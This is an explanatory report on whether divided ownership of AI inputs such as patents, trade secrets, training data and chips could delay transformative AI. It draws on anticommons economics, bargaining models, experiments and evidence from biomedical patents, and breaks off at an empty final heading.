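# Whether fragmented ownership of the ingredients of transformative AI could delay or prevent its development

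## The question, and who owns what AI is made from

Companies that build artificial intelligence depend on many things other people own. Rival firms and universities hold patents on some of the techniques, millions of writers and photographers own works that AI models are trained on, and a few manufacturers supply the chips. Any of these owners can refuse to deal, ask for more than a developer wants to pay, or go to court. Lawyers and economists have argued since the 1990s that a product can stall when too many owners must agree to it. If that is true of AI, divided ownership might delay or even prevent the development of the most powerful systems. That would alarm people who expect great benefits from AI and might relieve people who fear it.

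This report concerns *transformative AI*, which Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as future AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He defined it by its effects, not its design, so even if an owner blocks one way of building it, a developer could still build it another way.

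People have asked this question about AI since at least 2012, when a contributor to an online forum suggested patenting every possible design for a general AI and licensing none until someone had ensured that such an AI would be safe. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked whether patents would slow the field in a post republished as Techdirt's *Stupid Patent Of The Month* (2017). In *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, Calvin and Leung (2020) surveyed why companies were patenting AI techniques while sharing much of their work freely. Ponton (2024), in *The Tragedy of the AI Anticommons*, raised the concern about training data rather than patents.

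### Four ingredients

In this report, an *ingredient* is anything a developer must have to build transformative AI, and a *blocking right* is any legal right or practical power that lets one owner keep others from using an ingredient. The ingredients fall into four groups, each with a different usual blocking right.

*Methods* are the techniques for building and training a model, such as the layout of a neural network or the procedure that adjusts it during training. Patents can block others from using them. Google, for example, holds a patent on dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any one of them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned in a post that Google could forbid everyone else to use dropout until 2032. Some developers have organised against the general risk. In April 2026 Anthropic, Meta,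 Microsoft, IBM and the drug company Genentech set up a shared commons for foundational AI patents, according to *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026).

*Know-how* is what a company has learnt about making the methods work and has not published. An issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) lists hyperparameters (the settings that engineers choose before training begins), optimisation techniques and the design of data centres as examples. Companies protect all of these as trade secrets. Talisman's *When the Commons Disappears* points out that OpenAI's published description of GPT-5, from August 2025, gives no information on the model's size, its training data or the computing that went into it.

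*Training data* is the text, code, images and recordings from which a model learns. Whoever wrote an article or took a photograph usually holds the copyright in it, and a developer that has gathered and cleaned a few billion such items treats the collection as a trade secret. According to Goldstein and Salib (2026), AI companies now compete to engineer the best virtual environments, in which a model learns by doing, rather than to amass the most data. A developer can build these environments itself, so relying on them more may reduce what it needs from outside copyright owners.

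*Chips*, with the data centres that house them, supply the computing. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, name computing and high-quality data as the two critical inputs to generative AI. Intellectual property plays a part in chip-making, but a developer is more likely to go short of chips because the only supplier declines to sell or a government refuses an export licence. A developer that rents computing instead also has few suppliers to choose from. According to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence*, three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing.

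### What a patent, a copyright and a trade secret can stop

The rules below are those of the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. The Congressional Research Service's *Intellectual Property Law*, a briefing for the US Congress, distinguishes four main kinds of federal protection. All but trademarks, which cover brand names, affect how AI is built. These three differ in what the owner can forbid, to whom, and for how long.

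Under the U.S. Code's *Infringement of patent* section, anyone who makes, uses, offers to sell, sells or imports a patented invention without authority infringes the patent. This covers a company that uses a patented method to train a model, even if it does so in secret and never sells the method. A patent usually lasts twenty years from the date of the application, and the Congressional Research Service notes that anyone else who wants to practise the invention in that time needs the owner's permission. But the owner has to find the infringer and sue, and a judge may order the infringer to pay without ordering it to stop. Patents are also national, so the owner of an American patent can't use it to sue over what a laboratory does in another country, as Calvin and Leung explain.

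Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a work down or records it, and it lasts much longer. For most works created today, it runs until seventy years after the author's death, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the owner of a registered copyright can ask a court for damages or an order to stop the infringement. Copyright covers less, however. It protects the author's expression but not ideas, processes, systems or methods of operation, according to the 2022 edition of the Congressional Research Service briefing. A company can therefore use copyright to stop a rival from copying its source code, but not from writing new code that does the same thing. The law also excuses some copying as fair use, which courts judge by the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user took and the harm to the owner's market.

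A trade secret is valuable information that its owner keeps confidential. Protection has no fixed term and ends when the information becomes public. The owner can act only against people who obtained or passed on the secret wrongfully. The U.S. Code (2021) counts theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper means. It expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation, so a researcher who works out a rival's training recipe from scratch isn't liable to the rival under trade secret law.

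Suppose two laboratories independently develop the same technique a month apart. Copyright and trade secret law give the first no claim against the second, because both prohibit taking something from the owner, and the second laboratory took nothing. Patent law prohibits the use itself, so if the first laboratory holds a patent, it can sue the second without showing that anyone there had heard of the invention. Mark Lemley, a law professor, observed in *Should Patent Infringement Require Proof of Copying?* that neither land law nor any other part of intellectual property law gives an owner this power. Patent law has rare exceptions, including a defence for some businesses that were already using the invention commercially.

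Lemley was responding to Vermont (2006), who argued in *Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement* that inventors should not be liable if they made an invention independently, before receiving notice that someone else already had. Vermont thought this change would reduce duplicated effort and spread inventions further while leaving enough reward for inventing. He conceded that it would weaken the incentive for inventions that several people are likely to make. Much of AI research fits that description, because well-funded teams read the same papers and work on the same problems. Under current law, a patent is the only one of the three rights that could stop a capable developer from using an idea it had discovered independently.

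### Moscow's empty shops

All of this concerns what a single owner can do. The idea that many owners can together do more damage than any of them intends takes its name from *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, a 1998 paper by the legal scholar Michael Heller. Heller asked why so many shops in Moscow stood empty while the street kiosks in front of them were full of goods.

Heller argued that too many people could say no. Soviet law had protected state property by requiring several officials to agree before anyone changed its use. These vetoes made little practical difference while all the officials answered to the same state. After the Soviet Union collapsed, each holder of a veto could act independently and charge for its consent. Heller counted thirteen governmental and semi-governmental bodies with a say over commercial premises. Individual flats, whose residents had the only real claim,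 passed quickly into private hands, but communal apartments, in which several families shared a kitchen and a bathroom, took much longer to turn back into single homes.

Heller called such a resource an *anticommons*, reversing the tragedy of the commons, in which many people overuse a resource, such as a fishery, because nobody can shut the others out. An anticommons goes to waste because it has many owners who can each shut the others out, leaving nobody with an effective right to use it. Heller added that reassembling the rights into a usable bundle can then be "brutal and slow".

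By 2010, more than three hundred articles had applied the idea to fields from environmental law to intellectual property. That year, Brian Sawers argued in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia* that the original Moscow example did not hold up. He noted that nobody had counted the empty shops, and that street selling dominates retail in most poor countries, including cities where property rights are not split in this way. Kiosks need little capital, which suited a city where small businesses could hardly borrow, and very small traders can partly escape tax inspectors, corrupt officials and gangsters. Heller had assumed that corruption affected different kinds of property about equally, but Sawers cited an estimate that Russian businesses paid some $33 billion a year in bribes and individuals a little under $3 billion. Shops may therefore have lagged behind flats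 for reasons unrelated to vetoes.

Street selling elsewhere shows that a city can fill with kiosks without an anticommons. This doesn't prove that Moscow's thirteen vetoes did no harm, but Sawers has shown that the famous case is weak evidence. He also objects more generally that veto holders are easy to count, but calling the result an anticommons requires judging that people use the resource too little compared with some standard. The same is true of AI. A long list of patents and copyright owners establishes only that many people could object. It takes separate evidence to show that developers did less, or did it later, because of them.

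### One owner or many, and dearer, later or never

When a single owner can block a developer, the result depends on what that owner wants, which may be money, access to the developer's own patents, or a weaker competitor. Under *fragmented ownership*, one product needs the consent of many separate owners, and the project can fail even if every one of them would sell at some price. Having many owners is not enough to create this problem. A trader who wanted a Moscow shop needed each of the signatures, but a developer with millions of books can leave out one novelist's work with little effect. Novelists become a serious obstacle only if a great many of them can refuse at once, which is the case in which Ponton fears the end of AI.

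Writers on the subject also tend to conflate the claims that ownership makes AI more expensive, that it delays AI, and that it prevents AI. A licence fee moves money from developers to owners and need not delay anything. It causes delay if the developer has to buy less computing as a result. Suppose a developer pays a tenth of its training budget to rights holders, and the computing that the budget buys doubles every year. The developer then reaches any given scale of training about eight weeks late (log₂(1/0.9) years). If the owners took half the budget, the delay would be a year. These numbers are invented, but while the computing that developers can buy grows at anything like this pace, even large fees cause little delay.

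Longer delays come from lawsuits, drawn-out negotiations, and engineering work to avoid a patent. But a delay to one company can delay the technology by less, because another developer may finish first. If developer *i* would finish at time *tᵢ* and legal trouble delays it by *dᵢ*, transformative AI arrives at the smallest value of *tᵢ + dᵢ* among all developers. So if a court order stops the leader for five years and an unhindered rival was six months behind, the technology arrives only six months later.

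Preventing transformative AI would be much harder than delaying it, because the block would have to hold against every workable design, in every country, indefinitely. A patent expires after about twenty years and applies only where it was granted. Trade secret law does not protect against someone who makes the same discovery independently. Copyright can outlast everyone now working on AI, but it does not cover ideas or methods, and a developer can license, commission or generate other training material. Control over chips has no fixed expiry date, so a sole supplier or a government can withhold them for as long as nobody else learns to make them.

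## Why a product that needs many owners' consent can stall

Economists could explain much of Heller's problem long before he named it. In an 1838 chapter, the French mathematician Augustin Cournot studied the price of brass, which is made from copper and zinc. He assumed that neither metal had any other use and that both cost nothing to produce. He found that brass costs more when one monopolist sells the copper and another sells the zinc than when a single monopolist sells both (Cournot 2008, reprinted in *Competition Policy International*).

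Legal rights are *complementary* when they are worth little to a user who doesn't obtain all of them. For example, two patents might cover different steps of the only process for making a product, so a manufacturer would need both.

### Ten fees on one product

Heller had remarked that nobody had yet written a formal model of the anticommons. Buchanan and Yoon (2000) supplied a Cournot-style model in *Symmetric Tragedies*. They imagined a parking lot where every driver needs a green ticket from one seller and a red ticket from another. Each seller sets a price without consulting the other, and fewer drivers park as the combined price rises.

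Suppose a product needs the consent of *n* owners, and owner *i* charges a fee *pᵢ* for each unit of use. Let *P* be the total of these fees and *Q* the amount of use, scaled so that *Q = 1 − P*. Use is highest when the product is free and stops when the total fee reaches 1. Giving consent costs an owner nothing, so owner *i* earns *pᵢ(1 − P)*.

An owner who raises its fee slightly collects the increase on all the remaining use, which is *1 − P*, but loses *pᵢ* on each unit of use lost. The owner stops raising its fee when the gain equals the loss, at *pᵢ = 1 − P*. Every owner makes the same calculation, so they all charge the same fee and *P = npᵢ*. Substituting gives *pᵢ = 1/(n + 1)*, so the total price is *n/(n + 1)* and use falls to *1/(n + 1)*.

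| Number of owners | Fee charged by each | Total price | Use | Owners' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.083 |

Each of the ten owners asks for less than a fifth of what a single owner would charge. Even so, use is less than a fifth of what it would be under a single owner, and the ten together earn only a third as much, so both the owners and the user are worse off.

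They do this because each owner keeps all of a fee increase but bears only part of the damage. Suppose two owners start by charging 0.25 each, which adds up to the single owner's price, and each earns 0.125. If one raises its fee to 0.375, its income rises to about 0.141, but the other's falls to about 0.094, so their combined income drops. The other owner can reason the same way, and they end up charging 0.33 each.

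The straight-line demand curve is only a simplifying assumption. Shapiro (2001), in *Navigating the Patent Thicket*, proved a more general version for patents. A single owner of the necessary patents would set the markup, as a share of the product's price, at *1/ε*, where *ε* measures how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises. With *N* separate owners, the markup is *N/ε*, which Shapiro describes as *N* times the monopoly markup. The price need not rise *N* times, because buyers may become more sensitive to price as it rises. In the table, the price with ten owners is slightly less than double the price with one.

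In this model, making the product more valuable does not shrink the problem. If demand is *Q = a − P*, where a larger *a* means a more valuable product, each of *n* owners charges *a/(n + 1)* and use is also *a/(n + 1)*. A single owner would allow use of *a/2*. The ratio of the first level of use to the second is *2/(n + 1)* whatever the size of *a*, so ten owners always hold use to about 18% of the single-owner level. If the product becomes ten times as valuable, every fee becomes ten times as large. Use still rises with *a*, however, and stays above zero for any finite number of owners. Taken alone, the pricing problem is a stronger reason to expect less of a valuable technology than to expect none of it.

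The owners can solve the problem by setting the price together. If all ten agreed on a single package price of 0.50 and split the income, each would earn three times as much and the user would pay less. Cournot pointed out that this is unusual, since buyers normally suffer when sellers combine. Owners have often set prices together through patent pools, where they license their patents jointly on common terms. They could do better still by including the user in the agreement. If the user paid a lump sum instead of a fee on each unit, use would rise to its full level of 1, and the owners and the user would have more to share than under any arrangement in the table.

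### Building on everything that came before

The number of owners can grow over time. Shapiro compares research to a pyramid in which anyone adding a block must first get permission from everyone who placed an earlier one. A small extension of the model suggests how much this could matter.

Suppose each innovation needs the consent of whoever owns each earlier one, so the first needs nobody's consent. The owners know only that a project is worth somewhere between 0 and 1 to its developer, with every value equally likely, so the developer accepts a total fee of *P* with probability *1 − P*. A proposed project then has a 1/2 chance of going ahead when there is one earlier owner and a 1/10 chance when there are nine. On average, developers have to propose 55 projects to get the first ten innovations and another 155 to get the next ten. If one owner held all the earlier rights, those figures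 would be 19 and 20.

This sequence keeps slowing but never stops. The example overstates the slowdown in some respects. Patents expire, so in a slow field the oldest claims drop out as new ones accumulate. Innovators can also expect to collect fees from later innovators, which makes some otherwise unprofitable projects worth starting. Still, the example shows that a field where every advance depends on all the previous ones is far more exposed to this slowdown than one where each advance depends on only two or three.

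### Why the owners do not simply agree

Owners may fail to agree on a joint price even when all of them would gain from one. According to the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, people who can bargain without transaction costs will reach the efficient outcome whoever holds the rights. Bargaining among many owners goes wrong for several reasons, and the simplest is that an owner can gain by signing last.

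Suppose a project is worth 100 and needs ten owners' consent, which the developer buys one at a time with nonrefundable payments. At each step, the developer and the current owner split equally what the developer would have left after paying the remaining owners. The last owner gets 50, because the developer can't recover its earlier payments and receives the 100 only if that owner signs. The ninth owner gets 25, and the payments keep halving back to the first owner, who gets about 0.1. The developer also gets about 0.1. So no owner wants to go first, and the developer has little reason to begin.

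The developer can instead offer a contract that takes effect only if all ten sign. That removes the advantage of waiting, since nobody gets paid early. But each owner can still block the agreement by refusing to sign, and can use that threat to ask for a larger share.

Agreement is also hard to reach because only the owner knows how much they would lose by consenting. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that requires unanimous agreement, where each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose from a yes. They proved that if these private values are independent, under very mild conditions the probability of reaching an efficient yes goes to zero as the number of people grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that a yes would be efficient.

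In a made-up example, a developer needs every owner's consent and would gain 0.8 per owner from the project. Half of the owners would lose nothing by consenting, and the other half would lose 1. The average loss is 0.5, so the project is worthwhile, but the developer cannot tell the two kinds of owner apart. If it offers everyone 0.8, the reluctant owners refuse, and the chance that a group of ten contains none of them is about one in a thousand. If it offers more to owners who say they are reluctant, the willing ones have a reason to claim the same. Paying everyone 1 would cost more than the project brings in.

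When there are only a few owners, the willing ones might still be honest, because an exaggerated claim could prevent a deal they would profit from. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, explain that this risk is the only incentive for honesty, and that it weakens as the group grows and each person's answer has less effect on the decision. They prove that in a large group, a bargaining procedure that treats everyone alike either leaves things as they were or forces a change on some people against their will. They also extend this result to groups whose members know a good deal about their neighbours but little about people further away.

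High stakes help. In the example, a developer that gained 1.2 for each owner could pay each of them 1 and still have something left over, without needing to know who was exaggerating their losses. The owners might still hold out for a larger share of its gains, but hidden losses alone could no longer block the project. Whether a developer of transformative AI could do the same depends on how much the most reluctant owners want, and on whether they would accept money at all.

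Lehrer and Neeman give an example from American oil. When several landowners sit above one reservoir, it is more efficient to run it as a single field, which is called unitisation. People in the industry generally agreed on this. Yet Libecap and Wiggins, whom Lehrer and Neeman cite, reported that as late as 1975, up to 60% of the oil fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were still not completely unitised, although Americans had first discovered petroleum in 1859. This is good evidence that bargaining can fail for a very long time when a lot of money is at stake. It is weaker evidence that a technology would stall, because landowners who failed to agree could often keep pumping, so the failure wasted oil and money but did not stop production.

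### Asking for more once the money is spent

The examples so far assume that the developer knows whom it must pay. *Hold-up* means demanding more from a user who has already invested and can no longer easily switch. Shapiro considers it a serious problem wherever thousands of patents might apply to one product. He noted that the United States granted nearly 5,000 patents relating to microprocessors in 1998 alone.

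His argument depends on timing. Suppose a manufacturer could have avoided a patented feature at no cost while designing its product. At that stage the patent owner can charge almost nothing. But the manufacturer may not know about the patent, or the patent office may not yet have granted it. Once the product is in large-scale production, avoiding the feature might require a major redesign, interrupt the factory, and make the new version incompatible with the old one. The manufacturer might also owe damages for units already sold. If all this would cost it 40, the patent owner can ask for anything up to 40, even though the feature is no better than what the manufacturer could have used for free.

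Many patents on one product make this worse. Each owner may ask for a royalty that looks modest, but together the royalties add up to a large burden, which lawyers call *royalty stacking*. The pricing problem also applies, because no owner considers how a higher royalty affects the others' income. Shapiro thought companies could do a good deal about this pricing problem by licensing their patents together. But a manufacturer can't negotiate in advance with an owner it doesn't know about, and he thought companies could do relatively little about hold-up without patent reforms, such as better information about patents likely to issue or a chance to challenge them before they issue.

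Fear of hold-up can stop a project before it starts. In the earlier model with demand *Q = a − P*, suppose that the developer uses the technology itself. The technology would be worth *V = a²/2* to the developer without fees, but only *V/(n + 1)²* after *n* owners have set their fees. Suppose also that the developer spends *F* on development before the owners set those fees. The owners have no reason to take *F* into account, because the money has already been spent. A developer that foresees this will begin only if *V* is larger than *(n + 1)²F*. This means *V* must be more than four times the development cost with one owner, and more than 121 times with ten.

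The exact multiples depend on the assumption of straight-line demand and should not be taken as estimates for any real technology. The more useful result is that when the developer has to commit a large sum first, separate ownership can prevent a project entirely, not just reduce use. A sufficiently valuable project still clears the threshold, so higher stakes can overcome this obstacle, though they don't reduce the proportional loss of use. The owners would also do better by promising low fees in advance, if the developer could hold them to it.

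### Students as owners

The theory assumes that owners calculate carefully and care only about their own income. Experimenters have tested how people behave when each owns one piece of something a buyer wants whole.

Depoorter and Vanneste, in *Putting Humpty Dumpty Back Together*, gave three hundred students written scenarios in which each student was one of five owners, and each owner's part had a market value of $50. In one test, the buyer needed two, three, four or all five parts, and twenty students answered each version. On average, the students asked for $64.60 for their part when the buyer needed two parts and $100.10, twice the market value, when the buyer needed all five.

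The students clearly saw that being indispensable was valuable. But a buyer who needs only two of five identical parts can choose the owners who ask for less, and that competition should bring the price down to about $50. Asking for $64.60 in that case looks like an opening bid, and the other prices may have been opening bids too.

In a further test, 84 students learnt how large a surplus the buyer would make by combining all five parts. For surpluses between $300 and $10,000, each student asked for roughly a quarter of the surplus, regardless of its size. Five such demands add up to more than the whole surplus. In the $10,000 version, the five average demands came to about $12,300. As the model predicts, the demands grew with the surplus.

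Uncertainty made matters worse. When Depoorter and Vanneste told forty students that the project had only a 10% chance of producing any surplus, each asked for about 14% of the surplus it would produce if it succeeded. Together, the five demands were about seven times the project's expected value, and with a 1% chance they were about 57 times the expected value. The students seem to have focused on the best possible outcome without allowing enough for how unlikely it was. If real owners think this way, fragmented ownership would most hinder research with a small chance of an enormous payoff.

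The students had no money at stake in these answers and would have lost nothing if the buyer walked away. Depoorter and Vanneste left negotiation to later research, though they cited earlier work suggesting that opening prices influence where a negotiation ends. Their figures measure how far a buyer would have to talk the owners down, but not how often the buyer would fail to do so.

*From “Tragedy” to “Disaster”* (Vanneste, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which thirty psychology students played a board game in groups of three, with each group jointly owning two amusement parks. Every seven turns, players could take as much as they liked from one park, which used up its attractions. They could also bid to buy part of the other park, but a sale went through only if the bid exceeded the sum of the other two players' asking prices. On average, players took 4,523 euros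 from the first park and asked 26,797 euros for their consent to a sale of the second. Only one of the ten groups privatised both parts of the second park before play ended.

Vanneste and colleagues then gave written scenarios to 258 other students. In one version, each student co-owned a forest and had to name a price for letting another co-owner cut part of it. They were told that the sale was certain if every owner asked for no more than 10,000 euros. Above that, a payoff table showed the chance of a sale falling steadily to zero at 60,000. The students asked for 29,151 euros on average. In a matching version about an oil well, they asked for 27,397. Students who could instead take from the shared forest or well took only about 17,600.

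Buchanan and Yoon's model treats overuse and underuse as symmetric, so Vanneste and colleagues concluded that people behave worse when they hold vetoes than when they share a resource. They suggest that people regard a veto as property and feel no guilt about charging for it. The payoff table supports a simpler explanation of the asking prices. An owner who took the stated probabilities at face value would expect the most money by asking for 30,000 euros, which brings a 60% chance of a sale. The students asked for close to that amount, much as Cournot's monopolists would, even though the instructions warned them that high prices could leave the forest unused. Their restraint when they could use the forest freely may need a psychological explanation more than their asking prices do.

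### Workarounds, weak rights and private deals

All these results depend on the user needing every right. Shapiro says that a patent thicket is far less of a problem when a manufacturer can choose among designs covered by different owners' patents. If ten owners in the model each hold a right that the user could work around at a cost of 0.02 per unit, none of them can charge more than 0.02. The total price is then at most 0.20 and use is at least 0.80, compared with 0.50 under a single owner whose right has no substitute. In *Fragmentation in Property*, Schulz, Parisi and Depoorter reach a compatible result in a more general model, where underuse grows both with the number of owners and with how much the pieces are worth together.

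A substitute can help even if it is inferior. Winn and McCarter (2016) ran laboratory experiments on land assembly, in which a buyer tries to buy neighbouring plots from separate sellers. Introducing competition by giving the buyer a less valuable alternative plot reduced delay by 35.7% and almost eliminated failed assemblies. Participants still lost 11.5% of the gains available to them.

The owners must also be able to enforce their rights. An owner has little leverage if a lawsuit would cost more than it could recover, and it loses its veto if the judge orders only payment. Replacing a veto with a payment can let a project proceed, but it has drawbacks. When Winn and McCarter gave buyers the power of eminent domain, which lets them force a sale at a fair market price, the participants lost 18.6% of the available gains. Some of the loss came from spending to influence the official price,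 and some came from forcing out sellers who valued their land more than the buyer did.

Finally, Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that private contracts among the owners could produce an efficient result, but their pricing model assumes that something makes such contracts impracticable. This is a strong assumption for two or three companies that know each other and deal regularly. It is more believable with thousands of strangers, for the reasons Mailath and Postlewaite identified. Buchanan and Yoon add that some people who can refuse consent do not want money, such as environmental officials who can block a development and the "genuine zealot" whom no compensation will move. The prospect of higher royalties gives some owners a reason to join a patent pool, but not an owner who wants the technology stopped. That owner's refusal is enough to block the product if the right is enforceable and the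 developer has no way around it.

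## How far patents have held back earlier technologies

American universities had patented far more of their biology since 1980, when the Bayh-Dole Act let them own what they invented with federal money. In 1998, the year of Michael Heller's paper on Moscow's empty shops, Heller and Eisenberg warned in *Upstream Patents = Downstream Bottlenecks* that this could create an anticommons in medicine. A company developing a drug or a genetic test might need to license so many patents on "upstream" results, such as gene fragments and laboratory animals, that collecting the licences would cost more than the product was worth.

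Ten years later, after several teams had tried to test the prediction, the law professor Rebecca Eisenberg returned to it. In *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?*, Eisenberg (2008) concluded that patents had troubled scientists less than the early controversies suggested.

### What scientists reported

John Walsh, Wesley Cohen and Charlene Cho surveyed 414 biomedical researchers at American universities, government laboratories and non-profit institutes. By Eisenberg's account, only 32 of them, about 8%, believed that someone else's patent covered their work of the previous two years. Four of the 32 had changed their approach because of the patent, five had lost more than a month, and nobody had abandoned a line of research. Walsh and his colleagues also questioned 93 scientists who worked on three proteins of great commercial interest, where patents were much more common. Even there,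 only 3% had stopped a project because of a patent.

Only 5% of the scientists regularly checked for patents that might affect them, and few owners thought an academic worth suing. Physical materials caused more trouble than patents. Nearly a fifth of the scientists said their latest request for something like a cell line had been refused, and about one in fourteen abandoned a project each year because another academic had not supplied what they needed. Whether the material was patented made no significant difference.

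Surveys by the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave similar results. In the United States, a third of the more than 2,000 scientists surveyed had struggled to obtain some protected technology, but only about 1% had abandoned a project, and in Japan one respondent had abandoned a project. In Germany, only two of the respondents who had run into difficulties blamed having to pay royalties on several patents, the problem Heller and Eisenberg had predicted.

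These surveys covered mostly academics and asked about work they had already begun, so they would miss a company that read the patents and chose another project. Interviews come closer to detecting such decisions. For a chapter in *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy* (2003), Walsh, Cohen and Ashish Arora interviewed seventy people at drug companies, biotechnology firms and universities. They found almost no projects that had ended because negotiations failed, and one that had ended because of accumulated royalties. But lawyers at biotechnology firms said they studied the patents before a project started, and that too many could be a "show stopper" at that point.

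The American firms might begin with hundreds of patents that looked relevant and end up needing licences for a handful. Lawyers in Australia usually narrowed the list to two or three, and said a much longer list could block the work. German interviewees could tolerate one to three licences on a product, but thought seven or more endangered it. Dianne Nicol and Jane Nielsen, who ran the Australian study, could not establish the most important number, which is how often a long list had stopped a project.

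Genetic testing is the clearest exception to the reassuring evidence. Mildred Cho and colleagues interviewed the directors of 132 American laboratories that ran DNA tests. Because of a patent or licence, a quarter had stopped offering a test and 53% had decided not to develop a new one. Eisenberg points out that a single uncooperative owner could produce the same figures, and gives the example of Myriad Genetics, which controlled key patents on breast cancer genes. Its patents kept rival laboratories out and probably kept the price up, but women could still get the test from Myriad. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody could patent naturally occurring DNA, and other laboratories quickly entered the market.

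### Rights that came and went

Surveys record only what people notice and remember. Comparing patented discoveries with unpatented ones is also unreliable, because people tend to patent the more promising ones. Economists have therefore looked for cases where an intellectual property right began or ended for reasons unrelated to how promising the discovery was.

Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, whose work Eisenberg cites, used the delay between a discovery's publication and its patent to test whether patents affect how often research is cited. Biologists often publish a discovery within months, but a patent on it takes about three years to issue, so other scientists can use it freely until then. Murray and Stern took all 340 research articles that *Nature Biotechnology* published from 1997 to 1999 and found matching patents for 169 of them. They compared how often other scientists cited each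 of these articles before and after its patent issued, using the unmatched articles to account for how citations normally change with age.

After the patent was granted, citations fell by 9% to 17%, depending on the method, and the gap seemed to widen over the next four years. The fall was larger when the patent cited many earlier patents, a rough sign that a user might need several licences. This is some of the little direct evidence that patents do more harm when a field is crowded with them. Patents on research tools, which had worried Heller and Eisenberg most, reduced citations no more than other patents did. A fall in citations is an imperfect measure of lost research, since a scientist who fears a patent owner might continue the work and leave out the reference.

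In 1984, Harvard scientists genetically engineered a mouse prone to cancer, and the chemical company DuPont, which had funded the work, received an exclusive licence to the patent. DuPont forbade researchers to breed or share the mice, asked for yearly reports of their results and claimed rights to whatever they discovered. Some scientists bred their own mice anyway. After four years of negotiation with the US National Institutes of Health, DuPont let academics use the mice free for non-commercial work. Murray and colleagues found that citations to papers on the affected mice then rose by 20% to 40% relative to citations to papers on other mice (reported in Williams 2012, *Intellectual property rights and innovation*).

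The economist Heidi Williams studied a shorter restriction on a much larger number of discoveries. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and released every gene it sequenced. A private company, Celera, published a draft of the genome in 2001. Celera used contracts rather than patents to restrict use of its data on genes that only it had sequenced. Anyone could look at the data after agreeing not to redistribute it or use it commercially, and companies that wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Each restriction ended when the public project sequenced the same gene, and it had sequenced all of them by 2003. Drug companies knew the restrictions would end, but reportedly still paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Craig Venter, who led Celera, said that the companies "didn't want to wait for it".

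Celera's restrictions had covered 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in Williams's data. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Some of this gap arose because the public project had sequenced genes of known medical importance first, leaving Celera with less promising ones. After adjusting for this in several ways, Williams estimated that the restrictions had reduced research and product development by 20% to 30%.

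Her most informative comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene did not predict which year it came out. Scientists were soon publishing on both groups at the same yearly rate, but several years later they had still linked a smaller share of the later group to a trait or disease. Williams could not rule out that the extra year of restriction set research on these genes back by exactly one year, with the lag neither shrinking nor growing after the restriction ended. That figure is uncertain because the yearly differences between the groups were only just detectable.

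Gene patents, by contrast, had on average no quantitatively important effect on later work, according to Sampat and Williams (2019) in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* They matched the exact gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would have hidden any harm. To get around this, as Ouellette (2015) explains in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*, they used the patent examiner as a source of chance variation, since some examiners grant patents more readily than others. A second method gave the same result.

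The largest effect appears in a study of litigated patents. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2014) examined more than 1,300 rulings between 1983 and 2008 by the US appeals court that hears patent cases. The court assigns judges to cases at random, and some judges invalidate patents more often than others, so chance partly decides which patents survive. When the court invalidated a patent, later patents cited it 50% more often on average. The increase appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. It came entirely from cases in which a large company lost a patent and small firms then built on the invention.

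### From lost work to lost time

Of these studies, only Williams's comparison of the two release years measures delay directly. The other results can be roughly converted into delays. If a right cuts the rate of follow-on work by a fraction *s*, a normal year's work takes *1/(1 − s)* years. A 50% rise in follow-on work after a patent is invalidated implies that the patent had been holding that work to two-thirds of its normal rate.

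| Right | Studied by | Work lost while it was in force | Time to do a normal year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents on published biology | Murray and Stern | 9–17% | 13–14 months |
| DuPont's terms for mice | Murray and colleagues | 17–29% | 14–17 months |
| Celera's contracts | Williams | 20–30% | 15–17 months |
| Patents that reached the appeals court | Galasso and Schankerman | about 33% | 18 months |
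| Gene patents | Sampat and Williams | little or none | about 12 months |

After *T* years, the work around the right is about *sT* years behind. A patent of the second-to-last kind, enforced for fifteen years, would leave the work around it five years behind. The delay to the field as a whole is probably shorter. All of these comparisons count a project as lost if the scientist moved to a different gene, mouse or invention, where the work may have been almost as useful. Patents that reach an appeals court are also unusual, because someone thought them worth years of litigation.

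Removing a blocking patent can speed up the work of people who want to build on an invention but discourage the firm that made it. In *Patent Rights, Innovation, and Firm Exit*, Galasso and Schankerman used the same random assignment of judges to follow companies whose patents were invalidated. These companies cut their patenting by an average of 50% over the next five years, with most of the decline at small and medium-sized firms. Williams makes a similar point about Celera, whose entry may have led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner. If so, genetic research could have benefited overall despite Celera's restrictions.

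### Why the findings disagree

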